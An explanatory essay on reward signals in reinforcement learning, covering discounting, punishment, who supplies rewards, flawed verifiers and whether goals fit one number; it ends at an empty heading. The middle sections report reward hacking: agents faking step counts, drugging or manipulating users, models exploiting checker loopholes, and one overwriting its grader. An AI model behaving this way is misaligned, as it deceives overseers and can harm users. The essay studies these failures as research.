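# Reward as an agent's objective: who supplies it, how punishments are written, and what one number can specify

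## What a reward signal is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, which is high if things went well by the designer's standards and low or negative if they went badly. Over many attempts, a learning procedure shifts the agent's behaviour towards the actions that bring in more reward. Researchers have trained backgammon programs, walking robots and, more recently, language models in this way.

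In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a system learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. A reinforcement learner gets a score for the action it took, without being shown the correct one, and has to try other actions to find out whether they score higher. A designer who wants a robot to collect empty drink cans therefore has to write a rule that assigns numbers to events, and the robot learns from those numbers.

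### The loop

A robot that collects cans is a standard teaching example. In a simple version, the robot is the agent, and at each time step it observes whether its battery charge is high or low. It then chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to the charger. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation. The reward is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, and 0 at most other times.

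The agent's environment is everything that it acts on and cannot change at will. For a robot in an office, this includes the robot's own motors, sensors and battery as well as the office, because the agent is only the program that makes the decisions.

The state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. Most of the theory assumes that the state has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A tic-tac-toe board has this property because the order in which the marks were made does not affect what can happen next. The cards in a poker player's hand do not have it, because the opponent's earlier bets are evidence about cards the player cannot see. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, starts from the harder case, in which the agent keeps an internal state and updates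 it with each observation. He treats the case where the observation reveals the whole situation as a simplification.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For the robot, "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a complete policy. A policy may also involve chance, such as searching nine times in ten and waiting otherwise. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action, and that reward can also depend on chance. Suppose a search on a low battery brings in two cans, for a reward of 2, seven times in ten, and the battery runs out the other three times, so the robot has to be rescued, for a reward of −3. The expected reward of that search is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5. The theory uses these averages, so an action can be worth taking even though it sometimes ends in a punishment.

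### Return, discounting and value

The agent's learning procedure is designed to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time. Some tasks divide into episodes, which are runs that end, such as a game of tic-tac-toe, and a plain sum works for these. Other tasks go on indefinitely. A robot that earned +1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, and so would one that earned +2, so their returns could not be used to tell that the second is doing better.

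The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and set between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ at 0.9, +1 for ever now comes to 10 and +2 for ever to 20. For a short episode, take the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use as an example:

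| Step | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.729 | 2.916 |

The return is 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916 = 4.016. With no discounting it would be 5. With γ at 0.5 it would be 2, because the discounted final reward would exactly offset the discounted penalty at the second step.

The return from any step also equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next one, and many learning algorithms depend on this relation. Working backwards, we get a return of 4 from the last step, 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the third, −1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 2.24 from the second, and 2 + 0.9 × 2.24 = 4.016 from the first, as before. The return from the second step is positive despite its reward of −1 because the later reward outweighs the punishment, so a route that includes a punishment can still be a good one.

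Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, justifies discounting as the mathematically simplest way to handle an interaction of unbounded length. But the discount factor, γ, also affects which behaviour is best. If an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 2 one step later, the later reward is worth 2γ, so the agent does better to wait if γ is above 0.5 and to take the 1 if γ is below it. If a robot earns 1 for getting out of a maze and 0 at every other step, then without discounting, escaping at the tenth step and escaping at the fiftieth both return 1, so the faster route is no better. With γ at 0.9, the returns are about 0.387 and 0.006. Whoever picks the discount factor is therefore specifying part of the goal, even if they picked it for mathematical convenience.

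The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. A five-by-five grid world, another teaching example, shows how value differs from reward. Each attempt to step off the edge gives the agent a reward of −1. Leaving one special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom edge. Leaving another gives a reward of 5 and moves it nearer the middle. If the agent moves at random and γ is 0.9, the 10-point square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge. The 5-point square has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

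If the best policy replaces the random one, the agent walks straight back up to the 10-point square each time and collects 10 points every five steps. The value of that square rises to 24.4, even though the rewards are the same. The designer sets the rewards, but the values also depend on the policy, and the agent has to estimate them from experience. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are mainly devoted to this estimation, because an agent that chose by immediate reward alone would never cross unrewarded squares to reach a rewarded one.

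Abel and Ho argue that their reward sequence "2, −1, 0, 4" has no meaning on its own. A return of 4.016 is good or bad only in comparison with the return of some other way of behaving. Doubling every reward in a task doubles every return but leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. On their account, rewards are like the written form of a sentence that refers to a preference for some behaviour over other behaviour.

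### Punishment and negative reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a punishment, or penalty, is a negative reward or a term that lowers the reward. It goes into the same sum as everything else, with no separate channel for punishment.

An early machine shows the effect in wood and glass. In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British researcher, described a tic-tac-toe player that he called MENACE. It had a matchbox for every position in the game, and in each box beads of several colours, one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game the operator added beads to the boxes used in play, as a reward, or took some out, as a punishment. If a box holds four red beads and four blue, red comes up half the time. Take out one red bead after a loss, and red comes up three times in seven. The move has become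 less likely, and that is all that the punishment consists of. (The beads also show how crude the feedback is. After a lost game the good moves lose beads along with the blunder.)

Psychologists use the same vocabulary differently, which can cause confusion. They call anything that makes a behaviour more frequent reinforcement, and anything that makes it less frequent punishment. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to whether something is added or removed. A mother who shouts at a child for running into the road is using positive punishment, because she adds something unpleasant and the running stops. Parents who take away a teenager's phone for coming home late are using negative punishment. Negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant. For example, a car's seat-belt alarm stops when the driver buckles up, so the driver buckles up sooner the next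 time.

In machine-learning papers, "negative reinforcement" means giving a bad output a negative reward so that the system produces fewer like it. Psychologists call that punishment and use "negative reinforcement" for a process that makes a behaviour more frequent. Readers who meet the phrase in a paper therefore need to check whether the behaviour is meant to increase or decrease.

The fields also differ in what they call a punishment. Psychologists use the word for a consequence that makes a behaviour less likely, while engineers use it for any negative reward. A negative reward makes an action less likely only if a better one is available, so it can be a punishment in the engineers' sense but not the psychologists'. For example, if every step in a maze earns a reward of −1, a competent agent still learns to take the steps along the shortest route out, because longer routes have a lower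 total reward.

### The textbook position

In the standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the environment sends the agent a single number, the reward, at each time step. The agent's sole objective is to make the total reward as large as it can over the long run. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how well things are going, but they don't take the comparison far. They use "reward" only for a number, never for an object such as food, and they doubt that an animal's brain contains a single master signal of this kind.

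A more general claim, the reward hypothesis, underlies this position. It holds that every goal or purpose can be described as making the expected value of one quantity as large as possible, namely "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, so separate scores for speed, safety and cost must first be combined into one. "Cumulative sum" means that only the total counts, however it came about. "Expected" means that the total is averaged over chance, as in the low-battery calculation.

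Sources differ slightly on who proposed the hypothesis. Abel and Ho trace it to Sutton in 2004, as do Bowling, Martin and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which set out to test how much a reward can express, credits both Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman, one of the paper's coauthors. The textbook's own notes say that Littman suggested it. The hypothesis has never been a settled result. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the assumptions that have shaped the field, and there are now theorems on when it holds.

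The textbook position is short, but it combines at least three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

One view is that the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even when the hardware that does it is inside the robot's body. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In Murphy's diagram, by contrast, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal.

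The reward is also supposed to express what the designer wants. The textbook treats this as the designer's duty and warns that it is easy to get wrong. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Such a program would get its reward from outside and pursue it competently, but the reward would not express what the designer wanted.

The last claim is that the agent pursues the reward. In textbook theory this is almost true by definition, because the theory treats an agent as something that maximises return. For a trained system, it is a factual claim that could be false. The learning procedure uses rewards to adjust the policy, but a finished policy can keep choosing actions after the rewards stop, and we have to observe it to find out what it then tends towards.

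Anyone who writes a reward faces these claims as practical decisions. Choosing who or what will produce the number tests whether it really comes from outside the agent. Fitting a goal into one number, and then setting the sign and size of the penalties, tests whether the number expresses what the designer meant. Whether the agent pursues the reward can only be tested on the trained agent.

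## Who or what supplies the reward, and how objective it is

The can-collecting robot's reward could come from a sensor that counts cans in the bin, a program that examines photographs of the office, or the office manager pressing a button at the end of the day. Many engineers would pick the sensor because it seems objective. That choice rests on the objectivity assumption, the belief that reward is feedback from the world, outside the agent's control and independent of anyone's opinion. But rewards often have some of these properties without the others, and the assumption leaves out the property that matters most to the designer.

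### Three meanings of "objective"

A reward is outside the agent's control if the agent can change the number only by doing the task. It is independent of judgement if nobody's opinion affects the score, so any two people reading the instrument get the same number. It is true to the goal if higher rewards correspond to more of what the designer wants.

| Source of the reward | Outside the agent's control? | Independent of judgement? | True to the goal? |
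|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss after each action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Points for captured chess pieces | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Tests in a file that a coding agent can edit | No | Yes | Until the agent edits them |
| A good teacher's grade for an essay | Yes, if the teacher is hard to fool | No | Largely |

A reward signal can be impartial but useless, like a coin toss, which carries no information about a goal. A teacher's grade is entirely a matter of opinion. It is still the best signal available for many purposes, although human ratings have their own problems.

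The judgement column covers only the moment of scoring. Even if a program counts the points, somebody's opinion determined that captures should earn them. A lot of the disagreement about objective rewards is about how far back to look for a human decision.

### Inside or outside the agent

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent to keep it out of the agent's control. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, replies that the world only changes state. When a can drops into a recycling robot's bin, the can moves, but nothing in the office issues a +1. The agent's own reward rule assigns +1 to this change, and a different rule could assign 0 or −1.

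Barto himself has defended a similar view. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that the usual picture, in which a critic in the outside world gives the agent its reward, is seriously misleading as a model of animals. An animal's reward signals arise inside its body, for example in its dopamine system. So they divide the agent's environment into an external environment, which is the world around the animal, and an internal environment, which is everything in the animal's body except the part that learns and decides. The reward comes from the internal environment. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, points out that food's appeal depends on how full the animal is, so the same external event can produce different rewards.

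The source of the reward doesn't affect the learning algorithms. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This calculation is the same whether the reward came from a sensor, a line of code or a person. Singh and colleagues note that the theory requires only that rewards stay within some bound.

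The two positions are also closer than they sound. Sutton and Barto use "outside" to mean outside the part of the machine that makes the decisions, while Goldberg uses "inside" to mean that the rule comes from the machine and its makers rather than the world. A reward rule that sits in the robot's own computer but that the robot's policy can't change fits both descriptions.

The dispute affects how people treat the reward. If we say that the environment gave a low reward, we make a decision sound like a measurement, and we may forget to ask whether the decision was a good one. Goldberg's description is better on this point, but Sutton and Barto's is better as an engineering requirement because it identifies the part that the policy must not be able to alter. Drawing the reward outside the agent in a diagram does not enforce this requirement, since a policy that can write to the file holding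 the reward rule can still control the reward.

### Searching for a reward that works

If somebody has to choose the reward rule, it seems natural to reward exactly what one wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto show that this can be a mistake. They separate two things that the word "reward" usually covers. One is a fitness function, F, which scores an agent's whole life from the point of view of evolution or of a designer. The other is the reward function, r, from which the agent learns while it lives. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

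r\* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate reward functions, and h is the history that results when a particular agent learns from a reward function r in a particular environment. E is the average over the environments the agent might face. To find r\*, one has an agent learn from each candidate in many environments and records the fitness of each resulting history.

In the main example, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners change from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. It therefore has to keep walking between the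 two corners.

The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. These were the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Thirst does not count toward fitness, but this reward penalizes it. While the agent is hungry, which is nearly always, being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value did better than no penalty. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank a great deal and did not eat enough.

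Given unlimited experience, a Q-learning agent rewarded only for food would learn that the walk to the water is worthwhile. But this agent has only one lifetime, and the benefit of a drink comes many steps later, when it gets back to the food. The thirst penalty gives it feedback immediately. The best reward therefore depends partly on the learner, and a faster learner might do best with a different one.

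In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could earn fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. Agents that learned from it practised on the empty boxes and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared.

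These results show that a reward can serve a goal well without resembling it, so the test of whether a reward is "true to the goal" is what the agent does after learning. But the method relied on simulating thousands of lifetimes and discarding the bad ones, which the owner of a real robot cannot do. The search also moves the human choice from the reward to the fitness function, which somebody must still supply.

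### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most prominent recent case for taking rewards from the world. David Silver led work on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, and Sutton is the textbook's coauthor. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's proposed action before anyone knows how it turns out. They argue that an agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

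They want "grounded" rewards instead, signals that measure the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor from exam results. An agent looking for a stronger material could use tensile strength in a simulator. They also list error rates, profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels, among many others. They cite AlphaProof as evidence that an agent can go beyond its human examples. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

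A grounded reward can still be somebody's opinion. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake was tasty as grounded because the person has eaten it, whereas they count an expert's view of the recipe as prejudgement. Their distinction is about whether the score comes after the consequences. That timing is a good reason to prefer a signal, but it doesn't make the signal independent of anyone's judgement.

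They also see that a single measurement is not enough for a general assistant whose users have different aims. Their proposal has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or return exam results for one who asks to learn Spanish. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and the designers' system uses those reports to adjust which measurements count and by how much. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of learning from measurements.

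This closely resembles the search for an optimal reward, but with the user's satisfaction replacing fitness. It also returns human judgement to the top level, as Silver and Sutton intend.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind may be the future of AI but thinks the plan for steering them would fail. His examples use Silver and Sutton's own measurements. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, an agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on sleep, it could drug the user. If the reward is the result of a Spanish exam in five years, it could bribe the examiner, or spend the five years amassing money in case that helps. In each case the agent controls the measurement, even though the measurement doesn't depend on judgement.

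Silver suggested on a podcast that an agent told to make paperclips would notice when people became distressed, and that the system would shift to a different combination of measurements before it did much harm. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained to be done.

Byrnes replies to the two-level scheme by imagining a small learning system that sets the weights on a hundred measurements, guided by a user who presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help if every possible setting gives a capable agent a reason to do something terrible. If the user's feedback itself becomes the reward, the agent can get more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user.

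The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. A car will eventually leave the road if its steering wheel is held in any one position, so drivers keep adjusting the wheel. Similarly, a series of imperfect rewards might lead to acceptable behaviour if the agent never pursues one of them for long. Developers already do roughly this when they train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and train again. Byrnes accepts that this works today and expects it to keep working for a while.

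But the user's feedback can correct the agent only if it comes in time and the agent can't control it. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years. Such an agent could foresee the user's complaint and, if the current reward gave it reason to avoid the complaint, hide the cause or pressure the user. It would then have some control over the feedback, and their proposal includes no way to prevent this. Shorter goals would reduce the danger, as Byrnes notes, since an agent with an hour to improve someone's fitness has little use for a bribe. But they would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

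On balance, Byrnes is right that adjustable weights do not by themselves make a very capable agent safe. But his examples are thought experiments, and they assume that a trained agent will pursue its reward in situations nobody anticipated. That assumption needs separate evidence. The examples also don't show that adjustable weights are useless for a weaker agent under close supervision. Byrnes suspects that a good reward function for powerful agents exists, although he says nobody has found one.

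### Rewards from a program that checks the answer

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a result. In mathematics, the program compares a language model's final answer with an answer key. In coding, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code gives the right output for a given input. Of the rewards in wide use, this is the best candidate for an objective one, because nobody has to judge each answer and the model can't raise its score by sounding persuasive.

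Developers now train most openly available reasoning models in this way. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. A widely used procedure then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answers score about 1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The checker is the procedure's only source of information about correctness, so a wrong answer that it accepts gets the same score as a right one.

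Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. Their table of contents could fill a chapter, but the following measurements, all from papers of 2025 and 2026, give an idea of the range. (MATH-500 is a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software repairs.)

| What the researchers checked | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
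|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers, by fixed rules | 7–14% of correct answers on average | At most 1% of the accepted answers |
| General-science answers, by fixed rules | 42–65% of correct answers on average | Not reported in the survey |
| MATH-500 answers, by one set of fixed rules | 10.4% | None |
| MATH-500 answers, by a language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Repairs in SWE-bench Verified, by unit tests | Not reported in the survey | A known bad repair passed in 28.5% of sampled tasks |

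Fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. When researchers rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, four set-ups of common checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One set-up also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs, because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. The 28.5% figure comes from an attacker that made repeated attempts to get a bad repair through, and with a single attempt it was 18.4%.

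Who writes the tests also matters. When researchers had a language model write tests for repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the repair known to be correct.

OpenAI found the same kind of fault when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, even if every other problem was sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audited tests were used to grade models, not train them, but the checks used in training are of the same kind, and training on tests like these would teach a model to avoid some correct repairs.

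Formal proof checkers come closest to certainty. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a small core program that verifies every step of a proof, but it can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If the person who wrote the statement left out a condition, the model can earn its reward by proving something trivial. An audit of five benchmarks of this type reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements that anyone could prove and statements that nobody could. In these cases the checker worked correctly, and the errors came from the human translation of the problems.

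### What checking errors do to training

The damage depends more on the kind of error than on how often it happens. Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 30% of good ones, at random. A good answer then earns 0.7 on average and a bad one 0.1. The difference, 0.6, is what the model learns from. In general it is

J = 1 − (rate of wrong acceptances) − (rate of wrong rejections)

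With a perfect checker, J is 1. As J shrinks, learning slows. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 it favors wrong answers over correct ones. One group tested this by flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But J does not fully predict the outcome, because another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

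Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of the problems on the first attempt by the end, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A language model acting as a judge can also have loopholes that nobody put there deliberately. In another study, the judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and by the end of training 94.26% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

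Not every loophole leads to this. In one study, coding tests that accepted some wrong solutions raised the reward during training, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the model did not shift towards writing the faulty code. Whether a model finds a loophole seems to depend on how often it produces the trigger by chance and how reliably the trigger earns reward. Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a large one.

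### When random rewards improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, although a model should learn nothing when J is 0. Rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards helped little or did harm in other model families. The effect also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

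Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a standard feature of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model's behaviour. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, and that this model already tended to reason in a code-like style, which suits the problems.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then created new calculation problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse, as the theory predicts.

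Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept neither explanation in full. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and they also find gains in models outside the Qwen family. In their view, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and stronger models benefit. They also argue that their training questions do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though this is weaker evidence than a test of what the model can recite. They acknowledge that Qwen's developers reported a possible overlap with the dataset MATH-500 comes from.

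*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training language models on strings of random tokens (word fragments), with rewards set by coin toss. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random string. The effect appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that the instruction calls up behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates happen to strengthen.

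The cause is still unknown, but either way, an improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward was good, since the model may already have had the ability. In the Qwen experiment, random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct ones did, so we could credit only 7.7 points to the information in the reward. Anyone who claims that a reward taught a model something should also train the same model on random rewards, and test several model families on problems newer than the models. A more accurate reward doesn't guarantee a large improvement either. One checker was far more accurate than a standard alternative but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

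### Questions to ask of any source

Whether a measurement makes a good reward depends partly on who chose it and why. Examiners write Spanish exams for students who mostly cannot bribe them, and programmers write unit tests to catch their own mistakes. Neither had in mind a learner that would try thousands of answers and repeat whatever scored well, so even a long-respected measurement may be a poor reward.

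People have to read a sample of what the measurement accepted and rejected to find out what it misses. The sample should come from the agent's own outputs, early and late in training, because the errors change as the agent does. In one study, a language model that checked answers without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A single error rate would have hidden these differences and shown no sign that the reward was least reliable on the problems where the agent had the most to learn.

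The developer, the user, a company that supplies the checking software and, if nobody has prevented it, the agent may all be able to change the reward. In one experiment where a small model could overwrite the program that graded it, the model cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In agents that use software tools, one set of repairs to the graders cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

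## Whether the goal can be written as one number

A designer may be unable to express a goal through a reward even when the reward's source is accurate and hard to tamper with. For some goals, there is a proof that no assignment of rewards will work. It helps to recognise these goals early, because the designer will have to change something other than the rewards.

### A goal as a ranking of behaviours

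A proof of this kind must describe the goal without using rewards. In Abel and Ho's account, rewards stand for preferences. Those preferences can serve as the description, so the goal becomes a ranking of policies. A reward function expresses the goal if the policies the designer prefers have higher returns.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns from the rewards she gives him. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual runs. Naming only the best policy would leave out how the others compare. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire. Alice needs to specify this because training often ends with an imperfect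 policy.

Most of the results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They are standard because they let learning algorithms treat a long task one step at a time.

### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Because chance affects both the world and the agent, a policy produces a lottery over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time step onwards, she always prefers the lottery it produces. A Markov reward can represent her preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

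Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A goal breaks this condition if it includes values she cannot weigh against each other. Abel and colleagues suggest happiness and justice as an example in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, following the philosopher Ruth Chang. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a care robot's designer were indifferent between a happier patient and a fairer ward, making the patient slightly happier still would lead her to prefer that option, but if she could not compare the two, she might still be unable to after the improvement.

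Transitivity rules out cycles: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose a taxi should take whichever of two routes wins on at least two of speed, safety and price. Route A is the fastest, second safest and most expensive. Route B is the second fastest, least safe and cheapest. Route C is the slowest, safest and second cheapest. A beats B on speed and safety, B beats C on speed and price, and C beats A on safety and price. These preferences form a cycle, so we can't give each route a number such that the preferred route in every pair has the higher one.

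Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two options does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Limits on an average break this condition. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, staying in the burrow brings neither, and the budget is 1%. Foraging exceeds the budget, so staying is better. Mixing each option half and half with staying reverses the preference, because the first mixture brings an average of 5 units at a 1% risk, which is within the budget, while the second still brings nothing.

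The best plan for this animal is to forage half the time, but no single-number reward can make that plan better than both always foraging and always staying. If foraging is worth f and staying is worth s, foraging half the time is worth their average, which is never more than the larger of the two.

People also break independence when one option is certain. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome. The two choices differ only in that outcome, which is a million in the first and nothing in the second.

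Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there are odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A goal with an absolute priority violates continuity. Let A be arriving on time, B arriving a minute late, and C killing a pedestrian. A designer who accepts no risk of a death to save time prefers A to B when the risk is zero, but she prefers B to any gamble with a chance of C, however small, so there are no odds at which she is indifferent.

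The last condition, temporal indifference, limits how an earlier step can change the designer's preference between two possible futures. If a step t comes first, the preference must be γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. An earlier step can therefore weaken or cancel a preference, but it cannot strengthen or reverse it. A designer who wants a security robot to alternate between two corridors breaks this condition, because the designer's preference between the corridors reverses each time the robot patrols the preferred one.

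### Why these conditions are enough

Most of the proof dates from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meeting the conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity correspond to a utility. This is a number for each history, written u, such that the lottery with the higher average is always the preferred one. Bowling and colleagues set the utility of an empty history to 0 and call the utility of a single step t its reward, r(t). They then apply temporal indifference to the choice between a future h and no future at all:

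u(t, then h) − r(t) = γ(t) × (u(h) − 0)

Moving r(t) to the other side gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the rule for a return, in which the value of a run is its first reward plus the discounted value of the rest. Conversely, preferences that come from any such reward and discount satisfy all five conditions.

The discount here may differ from step to step, whereas the usual formula uses one γ throughout and can express fewer preferences. The designer's preferences determine the discount, so she does not choose it separately. Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure for recovering both the reward and the discount. For each outcome, it finds the odds at which the designer would be equally happy with that outcome or a gamble between the best and worst ones, which puts all outcomes on one scale. Suppose collecting one can is worth 1 on this scale and collecting two in a row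 is worth 1.9. The reward for a can is then 1 and its discount is 0.9, because 1.9 = 1 + 0.9 × 1.

So the reward hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five conditions, but not for every goal. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes a Markov reward assumes the goal meets all five, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They add that preferences are only one way to express goals, so the theorem may not cover some goals.

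Psychologists have shown many times that human choices often break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone who pursues it, so a person who chooses badly may still have a consistent goal. This reply works well for slips and miscalculations but less well for Allais's example, because some people stand by their choices after hearing the argument against them.

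Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness also fails for evolution. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and there is no fact about which of them is the better solution. They say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, and their example is not evidence against it, because evolution has no designer with preferences to express. The example shows that reward describes evolution poorly, but it leaves open whether a robot's owner can write down what she wants.

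### A task that no Markov reward can express

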